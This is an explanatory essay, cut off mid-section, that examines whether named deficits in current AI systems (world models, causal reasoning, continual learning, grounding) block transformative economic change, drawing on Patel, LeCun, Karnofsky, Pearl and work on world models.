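# Missing-ingredient arguments: whether a named deficit blocks transformative AI

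## What the argument says and what it leaves unsaid

In a missing-ingredient argument, someone names an ability that today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack and concludes that AI will not transform the economy soon. Four candidates come up often: world models (internal representations that predict how a situation changes), causal reasoning, continual learning, and grounding (a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for). Critics use the argument mostly against forecasts that AI will take over most human work within a few years.

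In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, made a clear version of the missing-ingredient argument. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models (neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions) to help produce his show. He rated their work tidying transcripts, picking clips and drafting passages five out of ten, but was more bothered that they never got better. A human editor improves over months by noticing what works, while the model starts each session from the same point. Patel therefore doubted that transformative AI would come in the next few years, though he was very optimistic about the decades after.

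### The form of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises, a date and a conclusion:

- Lack premise: current AI systems do not have ability X.
- Necessity premise: AI cannot transform the economy without X.
- Persistence premise: X will still be missing at date T.
- Conclusion: AI will not transform the economy by date T.

Most of the evidence that critics offer, such as a puzzle that a model fails or a job that it botches, concerns the lack premise. But the conclusion follows from the necessity and persistence premises alone. The persistence premise already contains the lack premise, because if X is still missing at T, it is missing now. A present failure therefore matters mainly as a clue to how long the failure will last. Anyone who goes straight from "models reason badly about causes" to "no transformation this decade" has assumed both necessity and persistence.

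The date matters too, because without one no observation could count against the persistence premise. It also helps the critic a little, because firms need time to adopt a new ability and rearrange their work around it. An X that arrives a few months before T comes too late, and how much earlier it must arrive depends on how fast businesses change.

Refuting a missing-ingredient argument does not show that transformation is coming, since some doubts about it name no missing ability and so could not be answered by improving the models. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise the economist Ben Jones's argument that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation.

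Patel is unusual in stating both of the premises that others tend to leave out, and he attaches a number to each, so a reader who disagrees knows what to dispute. On necessity, he was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had told him that even if AI progress stalled completely, firms could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel guessed that under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because being able to do the separate tasks in a job is not enough to hold the job. Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model of the time, could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned his preferences. On persistence, he put even odds on AI being able to learn on the job as well as a human, in any white-collar work, by 2032. Patel is an informed outsider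 who says he is not an AI researcher, and he draws on experience in a trade where the employer's taste is the standard of quality.

### What counts as transformative

The necessity premise means little without a definition of transformation. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Since this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky adds a longer definition that a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its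 wages. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

Human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are defined by how a machine's abilities compare with a person's, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be the less restrictive term, and explicitly included systems that transform the economy while lacking "many abilities humans have". His example was a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while remaining poor at much else. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* similarly suggests that a collection of narrow programs might change the world drastically before any single general system exists.

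In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser explains that a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" is much larger than the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which readers often took it to mean. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Yet yearly growth in world output per head more than doubled with each of those later revolutions, from 0.54% to 1.20% and then to 2.50%, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). Based on such comparisons, the paper's AI scenario multiplies growth by about 2.3, which falls well short of Muehlhauser's standard.

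Other writers prefer a threshold in economic growth. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021) examined the case for growth of 30% a year, against about 3% since 1900. At that rate the world economy would double every two or three years, instead of every twenty or thirty. He notes that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used 20–30% as her threshold for transformative AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe "transformative effects" in a scenario where growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital together. Their threshold, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, is productivity growth at least three to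 five times the historical average.

The choice among these definitions settles much of the dispute before any evidence is considered. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term only for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. On that definition the necessity premise is true almost automatically, because if a single paid job requires X, then AI without X is not transformative. But the conclusion is also much weaker, because AI could put half the workforce out of their present jobs and still not count as transformative. A critic who accepts a threshold of two or three times normal growth has to show that reaching it requires X, which is far harder.

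The sources differ on how much human work AI would have to do to speed up growth dramatically. Davidson thinks that AI could drive growth of 30% only if it could replace workers in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories, and a critic can reasonably say that those jobs require nearly every human ability. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and no rapid advance in robotics. They don't estimate how likely that scenario is, so it shows only that growth could happen this way in a fairly standard economic model. Karnofsky's comparison is the fairest basis for judging the argument, because it requires an enormous change but doesn't specify how AI must bring it about.

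### How developers build a current system

The lack premise is a claim about a particular kind of machine, and much confusion happens because people don't say which part of that claim is in dispute.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and gradually adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is awkward to use, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics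 and coding. One speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a recorded conversation, thought three to six months was a reasonable length for pretraining, partly because the model needs so much more work afterwards before it is useful to customers.

When training ends, the developers copy the finished weights to their data centres, and those frozen weights serve every user. Nothing that a user types changes them, although a company may use its records to train a later model. During a session, the model can take into account what is in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and its own earlier output. Models do improve from material in that window, which researchers call in-context learning, but they lose the improvement once the window is cleared. When a long session fills the window, some products replace its contents with a summary. Patel complained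 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would then undo an optimisation it had earlier worked out with him, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or test code. The program carries it out and puts the result into the context window, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The software around the fixed model is called scaffolding. It may include tools, memory files, automatic checkers and several copies of the model working together.

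The claim that "AI has no long-term memory" is true of a model's frozen weights but false of an agent that keeps notes in a file and reads them later. Testing the model alone cannot show whether notes are an adequate substitute for learning. Companies buy the whole system, so the premise that AI lacks some ingredient must be true of that system to support a conclusion about the economy.

### Three slips

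Even if AI does lack the named ingredient, reasoning from that fact can lead to a bad forecast. Three mistakes are common, and each goes unnoticed because it replaces one claim with another that sounds very similar.

A missing-ingredient argument can slip from "needed for human-like intelligence" to "needed for economic change". People often cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to support the view that AI will disappoint, but his argument is about human-level intelligence. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that machines will need a new approach to achieve human-like intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026) adds that one of his slides told anyone interested in human-level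 AI not to work on large language models. In the same slides, *World Models* (2026), LeCun grants that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asks why it still cannot clear a dinner table. The description of a podcast interview that May, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), says he considers large language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence, "despite being useful products".

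LeCun may well be right that language models lack a model of the physical world, and his reasons belong to the discussion of world models. But he does not claim that language models will change little, and his lecture does not address how much an economy would change if machines could write its software but not clear its tables. Anyone who cites him for a slow decade is adding the necessity premise, that transformative AI requires a model of the physical world. They would need to defend that premise, and could do so by arguing that a great deal of paid work is physical.

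People making these arguments can also treat a weakness at X as a complete lack of X. Patel writes that models lack continual learning and that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box. But he also reports that when he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. The model had learned something, though the learning did not last beyond the session. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied under the essay, thought models differ from humans in degree, because they judge their own work less reliably and gain less from each attempt but are improving on both counts. The distinction affects how long a deficit is likely to persist, since more training of the same kind may close a shortfall, while a true absence probably calls for a new method. Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they take a high score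 on a test of X as proof that a system has all the X a job requires.

The argument also moves from "not now" to "not soon", but identifying a deficit doesn't show how long it will last. Patel remarks that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT series, had only just come out seven years before his essay. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that a small group of researchers had been listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. He thought none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, but that unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow progress to a crawl. Current systems are built on pretraining on raw text, which is roughly that kind of learning.

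Other problems have taken far longer. Patel warns that even ideas that look simple in hindsight take time to work out. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the OpenAI model that showed what reinforcement learning on checkable problems could do. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied to his essay and agreed with nearly all of it, but put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, arguing that AI that automates programming will speed up AI research. The two accept the same deficit and largely agree about its importance. They disagree only about the persistence premise, and their estimates of when the deficit will go away differ by some four years.

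Arguments of this form are nearly as old as the field. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of a simple neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights. They proved that if each of the network's detectors takes input from only a fixed number of points, no choice of weights will let it tell, for pictures of every size, whether the number of black points is odd or whether a figure is connected. Their lack premise was therefore a theorem. They also conjectured that networks with more layers would probably be no more fruitful. That was a claim about persistence, and the training methods for such networks that spread in the 1980s overturned it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on having a body, on practical know-how and on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that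 programmers cannot write any of this down as explicit rules. His targets were programs made of such rules. Language models acquire their abilities without anyone writing the rules, so that part of his case does not apply to them. The part about bodies and situations does, and it survives in the complaints that language models lack grounding and a model of the world.

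## World models

Of the abilities that critics most often say AI lacks, a world model has the most developed theory, much of it LeCun's. In his April 2026 lecture, as Brown University reported it, he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Other researchers use the term more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps a system to understand, predict or decide. Language models arguably have a world model in Zhu's sense, since they can describe what happens to a dropped glass. The dispute is over whether they have one in LeCun's sense, and how accurate its predictions must be.

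### LeCun's case

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) begins with how quickly people learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly. LeCun attributes the difference to the teenager's rough knowledge of how heavy objects move, which lets them foresee the skid without trying it. On this view, common sense is a collection of models of the world that tell an animal what is likely, what is plausible and what is impossible.

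The same knowledge makes planning possible. In LeCun's proposed architecture, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them against the goal. The actor revises the sequence until the predicted cost is as low as possible and carries out the first step or two. Then the whole process starts again. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s. LeCun adds that the machine should learn its model of the world, mostly by observation.

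Longer plans need predictions at several levels of detail. LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) give the example of a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the traveller predicts that reaching the airport will bring them closer to Paris. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi.

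In 2022 LeCun gave two reasons why scaling up text prediction would not produce such a planner. The method suits text because a model can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but not to every possible next frame of a video. He also thought that these models had no internal variables for exploring different interpretations of a situation or searching for the best course of action, and that giving them a goal was "essentially impossible".

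LeCun's point about video still has force, but his point about reasoning and goals has held up poorly. Users now give agents goals in a sentence, and models write out and compare several approaches before they answer. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines among the things language models are not good for. Two years later, his slides credited AI with winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

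Yann LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as an alternative to models that generate video. In his example, a video shows a car approaching a fork in the road. A generative model has to predict the next frames in full, including unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. A JEPA instead passes the earlier and later parts of the video through encoders, networks that reduce each part to a summary of, for example, the car's position, direction and speed. Another network, the predictor, predicts the later summary from the earlier one. Because the earlier part doesn't show which way the car will turn, the predictor also receives a small extra variable, such as 0 for left and 1 for right. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and actual summaries, which tends to make the encoders leave out whatever is unpredictable.

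The encoders could give every video the same summary, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, training must also push the summaries to keep as much information as possible about the video, and the extra variable must carry very little information, or the predictor could copy the answer from it.

In 2022 LeCun said he did not know whether anyone could train a version with several levels on video, and he called the module that divides a task into subgoals the least understood part. He expected the whole project to take many years. At Brown in 2026 he still thought that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

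### Whether errors must pile up

LeCun has another argument that would apply even if language models knew a great deal about the world. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In the 2024 slides, LeCun assumes that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that language models are "doomed" without a major redesign, and he was still using the word at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

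With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps to about 37%, but this only postpones the problem to longer sequences. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes this as a half-life: the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and about every 700 at 0.1%.

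Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes every step is equally likely to go wrong, errors are independent, and no later step can repair an earlier mistake. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The assumption about repair matters most. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which develops the argument more formally, adopts it explicitly by using a measure of distance under which adding text can never bring an answer closer to a correct reference. That makes sense for a bank account number, where a wrong digit stays wrong, but much less for a proof or a program, whose author can go back and fix a mistake.

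Language models sometimes correct themselves. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer, then revise it to the right one. The probability of error then rises and falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, credit the point to the writer Gwern and describe such self-correction as routine in current models.

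Miranda proposes an alternative model in which a system is either on track or off track and can move between the two. Suppose a step goes wrong 1% of the time, and a system that is off track has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the mistake. The table gives the chance of being on track at the end.

| Steps | 1% error, no repair | 0.1% error, no repair | 1% error, 10% chance of repair |
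|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |

With repair, the chance of success levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the task. The 10% repair rate is only an illustration, and Miranda has not yet reported fitting the model to real systems. But the model changes the question from whether long answers are possible to how often a system catches its own mistakes, which researchers can measure.

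Scaffolding can also correct a model's errors. If a program reliably recognises a correct answer, and each independent attempt has a 37% chance of being correct, then ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite experiments in which sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. In another experiment they cite, letting GPT-4 explore and abandon lines of attack on a number puzzle raised its success rate from 4% to 74%. They note that taking the most common answer does not help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then goes wrong in the same way.

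Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute that every token matters equally. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context, and suggest that the number of these key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so reliability falls gradually. The measurement doesn't establish that slower growth. If 9% of tokens are key at every length and the rest are always right, success still decays exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly than if every token were key. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

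The worry has experimental support. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured errors in language generation and found that the accumulated error grew with roughly the square of the text's length, so later text was worse than earlier text. LeCun's formula also applies in full to mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If the risk of such a mistake is 0.1% per step, an agent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. An agent that can't learn from its mistakes by trial and error has to foresee what an action will do before taking it, which connects his two arguments. At Brown, he complained that almost no current agents can do this.

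### Looking for a world model inside a network

Researchers have looked for world models directly by training small networks on worlds simple enough to know completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network of the same general type as a language model on 20 million randomly generated games of the board game Othello, each written as a list of moves. They didn't give the network the rules or tell it that there was a board, yet the move it rated most likely was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

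The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the main network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes of an untrained network. Since a probe can find information that a network never uses, Li and colleagues also changed the internal activity to represent a piece as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

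Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a less encouraging result with turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their network almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, the map contained streets that don't exist, some at physically impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets reduced the network's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 67%. A network trained on random routes handled detours far better than one trained on the shortest routes, probably because its training data covered many more of the situations a driver can get into.

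In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that had worked out Newton's law of gravitation. The forces it predicted were wrong, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems.

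A network can learn a model of its world from sequences alone, but it can also predict sequences very well without learning one. The outcome depends partly on the training data. The networks in all three studies were small and learned from a single kind of sequence, so their failures do not show what a large commercial model lacks. Zhu suggests that large language models have better material to learn from because the internet contains so many descriptions of actions and their consequences, and that later training in interactive settings can strengthen what the models learn. The taxi study shows how to test for a world model by changing the situation and checking whether the network still performs well.

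### What competence at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

The environment is a finite set of states in which an agent can take at least two actions. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and a world model has to capture these transition probabilities. The agent can always see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a set order of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The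 depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of subgoals in any one series.

Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door, and the true answer is 30%. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves pressing the button 100 times. If the agent's first move is to the left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If its first move is to the right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent will go right when k is 10 and left when k is 50, because it should expect about 30 openings. The observer repeats the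 offer with every value of k, finds that the agent switches at around 30, and can infer a probability of about 30%. Doing this for every state and action gives the full set of transition probabilities, which is a world model in LeCun's sense.

The recovered probability differs from the true probability p by at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For the door, with δ at 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model, even for an agent that fails often. But an agent can be competent while knowing little about rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of some outcome, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

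The result does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

They tested the method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however much training data it got, which violated the theorem's assumption that it does reasonably well at all of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals. So the result may hold for agents whose competence is uneven, though the evidence comes from one very small environment.

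Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and that it can see the whole state of its environment. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof needs δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for its first move in each bet, and then played as well as possible, would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing about what it expected. Cifuentes also shows that an observer can recover the model from an agent that is competent at a much smaller set of goals than the original theorem's main statement requires.

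The theorem supports both critics and their opponents. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which is very hard when the world is open-ended and data are scarce. Where an agent cannot learn such a model in advance, they expect it will have to keep learning as it acts, at whatever speed the environment allows.

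The theorem is weaker evidence about language models than the paper's title suggests. It assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, but offices and markets are not finite and their rules change. It also assumes that the agent performs within a fixed fraction of the best possible on a whole family of multi-step goals, which nobody has shown for any language model. The theorem covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent skilled at repairing software need not know anything about kitchens. It proves that information about the environment can be recovered from the agent's choices, which Richens and colleagues distinguish from a claim that the agent uses that information to plan.

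The proof also depends on a first move that commits the agent to one bet. In much software work, an agent can try a change, run the tests and undo the change if they fail. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that can keep looking and reacting does not need an internal copy. Success at such work is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than success at tasks where the agent has to commit to a choice.

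### Why necessity and lack pull against each other

The claim that AI cannot transform the economy without a world model is hard to reconcile with the claim that current systems have none. The more strictly useful work requires a world model, the stronger the evidence that a system doing such work has one. If systems can do the work without a world model, their success is no longer evidence that they have one, but there is also much less reason to think that lacking one will limit AI's effect on the economy.

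As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a system has an adequate model of some line of work, and thinks a system with such a model would do well on a broad set of long tasks 90% of the time. If a system without one would do well only 5% of the time, seeing the system do well should raise the 30% to about 89%. If a system without one would do well half the time, the figure should rise only to about 44%. But a critic who makes this second assumption has accepted that a system without a world model has an even chance of doing the work.

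The critic's best answer is that the competence we observe is not real. The taxi network appeared to have learned Manhattan's street map until some streets closed, and a system that passes a test may fail similarly on the job. This is a good reply to arguments from benchmark scores, and the theorem supports it, since an agent that cannot cope with detours is not competent at a wide range of goals. The reply becomes less convincing as systems succeed at long, unfamiliar tasks in which conditions change.

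A critic can make the narrower claim that AI systems lack an adequate model of a particular domain. LeCun's evidence fits this claim, since it comes mostly from physical-world tasks such as driving, clearing a table and reading industrial sensors. No amount of success at programming would refute a claim about the physical world. But the critic still has to argue that transformative AI requires an adequate model of that domain, and the claim leaves open how long the deficit will last.

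### What LeCun's alternative has achieved

The best evidence on that last point comes from LeCun's own side. In June 2025 Meta researchers described V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on more than a million hours of internet video. According to the paper's abstract, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints, the model classified 77.3% of clips correctly in a test of motion understanding. It also beat earlier specialised models at predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next, although its top five guesses included the correct action only about 40% of the time.

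The researchers then trained a version to predict the effects of a robot's actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video. They installed it on robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any data from those robots or training it for the task. Given a picture of the desired result, the robots could plan how to pick up objects and put them in place. As in the planning LeCun described in 2022, the system imagines actions, predicts their results and picks the sequence that comes closest to the goal. But moving objects in a laboratory is much simpler than clearing a dinner table in a stranger's house, and it doesn't test the planning at several levels that LeCun's Paris example needs.

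The same project joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model and reported that the combined model had leading scores for its size on several video question-answering tests. The two approaches can therefore work together, so a company that wanted better physical predictions would not have to abandon language models.

LeCun has since co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his claim that the company's V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in video, and that he sees uses in industrial process control, power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing. Critics cite him to support the lack premise, but he and his investors are betting that a different training method can supply a world model. The persistence premise therefore depends on how soon that method, or an easier fix to language models,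 works outside the laboratory. LeCun warns that AI has always been harder than researchers expected, which is a reason to allow plenty of time. But his five-year estimate was for human-level intelligence, and a model good enough to run a chemical plant could arrive much sooner.

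## Causal reasoning

The world model in LeCun's proposal predicts the results of an action, so it is a kind of causal model. A separate line of criticism, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, concerns the evidence a system could use to learn such a model. Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation can answer certain questions about cause and effect.

### Three levels of question

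Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association is about what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention is about what would happen if we acted, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

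Answers at the first two levels can point in opposite directions. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) describes farmers in a dry region who decide whether to irrigate. Irrigation disturbs the topsoil and increases erosion, but farmers are more likely to irrigate permeable soil, which erodes less because water sinks into it. The table uses invented numbers for this example and assumes that half the fields have permeable soil.

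| Soil | Share of fields irrigated | Erosion without irrigation (tonnes per hectare) | Erosion with irrigation (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Impermeable | 20% | 8 | 9 |

Irrigating any given field adds a tonne to its loss, yet the irrigated fields lose 4.2 tonnes on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9) and the others lose 6.8. Someone with records of irrigation and erosion but not of soil might therefore recommend irrigation to protect the land. The average loss would be 6 tonnes if every farmer irrigated and 5 if none did. Pearl writes the intervention as do(irrigation) to show that someone sets whether a field is irrigated, which breaks the usual link between irrigation and soil. An experimenter could measure the effect by tossing a coin to decide whether to irrigate each field, and an analyst with soil records could calculate it by comparing fields with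 the same type of soil.

Suppose a farmer irrigated, lost 9 tonnes, and wants to know what she would have lost if she hadn't. According to the table, her soil must be impermeable, so the answer is 8. But even a randomised trial could not establish this if nobody recorded the soil. Losses of 3 and 9 tonnes would be equally common on irrigated fields, and losses of 2 and 8 equally common on the rest. The results would be the same if irrigation raised losses from 2 tonnes to 9 on some fields and cut them from 8 to 3 on the others, and in that case the farmer would have lost only 2. Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains that counterfactuals require a model of the mechanisms themselves, or at least some knowledge of its properties.

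### The theorem and what critics draw from it

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For almost every system, complete data from one level leave some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that if someone picked a system's mechanisms at random, the probability of an exception would be zero. In the farming example, the records without soil types would look the same in a region where farmers chose fields at random and irrigation did reduce erosion, so collecting more records of the same kind would never distinguish the two regions.

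The same paper explains that an analyst with partial knowledge of the mechanisms, in the form of a graph with arrows from causes to effects, can still sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from passive data. An analyst who has the soil records and knows that soil influences both irrigation and erosion can do this for the farms.

Critics apply the theorem to machine learning. Pearl (2018) presents seven tasks that he considers out of reach for systems that learn only associations, and he has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published the same year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly wrote that a network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated, but can less easily represent the reason, that children grow while they learn words. Pretraining on text looks like passive observation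 on a huge scale. If it is, the critics conclude, a language model cannot get past the first level, however large it becomes.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives reasons to think the upper levels matter for useful work. Courts ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and economists estimate what wages would have been if firms had not introduced industrial robots. A system limited to associations could not reliably do either.

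### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The theorem is about data on the system in question, but text also contains people's causal conclusions about such systems. A language model does not choose what it reads, but what it reads includes reports of randomised trials, descriptions of mechanisms and accounts of what happened when somebody tried something. "Irrigation disturbs the topsoil", for example, is a person's conclusion about an intervention, and it amounts to one arrow in a causal graph. A model that has learned enough such arrows has the partial knowledge that Bareinboim and colleagues say can link the levels. It also learns people's mistakes, and may not be able to identify them by reading alone.

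Agents can also intervene rather than rely on passive data, for example by changing a line of code and rerunning the tests. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning at the second level. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, since a human analyst who has the irrigation records but knows nothing about soil faces the same limit.

So the theorem doesn't show that language models must fail at causal questions. The critics have a stronger argument when they distinguish reciting causal knowledge from working it out. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked how temperature affects the frequency at which a crystal vibrates. The agent might look up the answer or remember it from training, or it might form hypotheses, run experiments and infer the answer from the results. Either approach is useful, but the first is little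 help when nobody has yet found the answer. Tests of causal reasoning therefore need sorting into those that reward recall, those that supply the facts and ask for a formal inference, and those that require discovery.

### Why adapting to change requires a causal model

Critics have a better theorem to support the claim that causal knowledge is necessary. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), an agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on an environment of linked variables. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable or shifting its values, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must do well after any such change without retraining.

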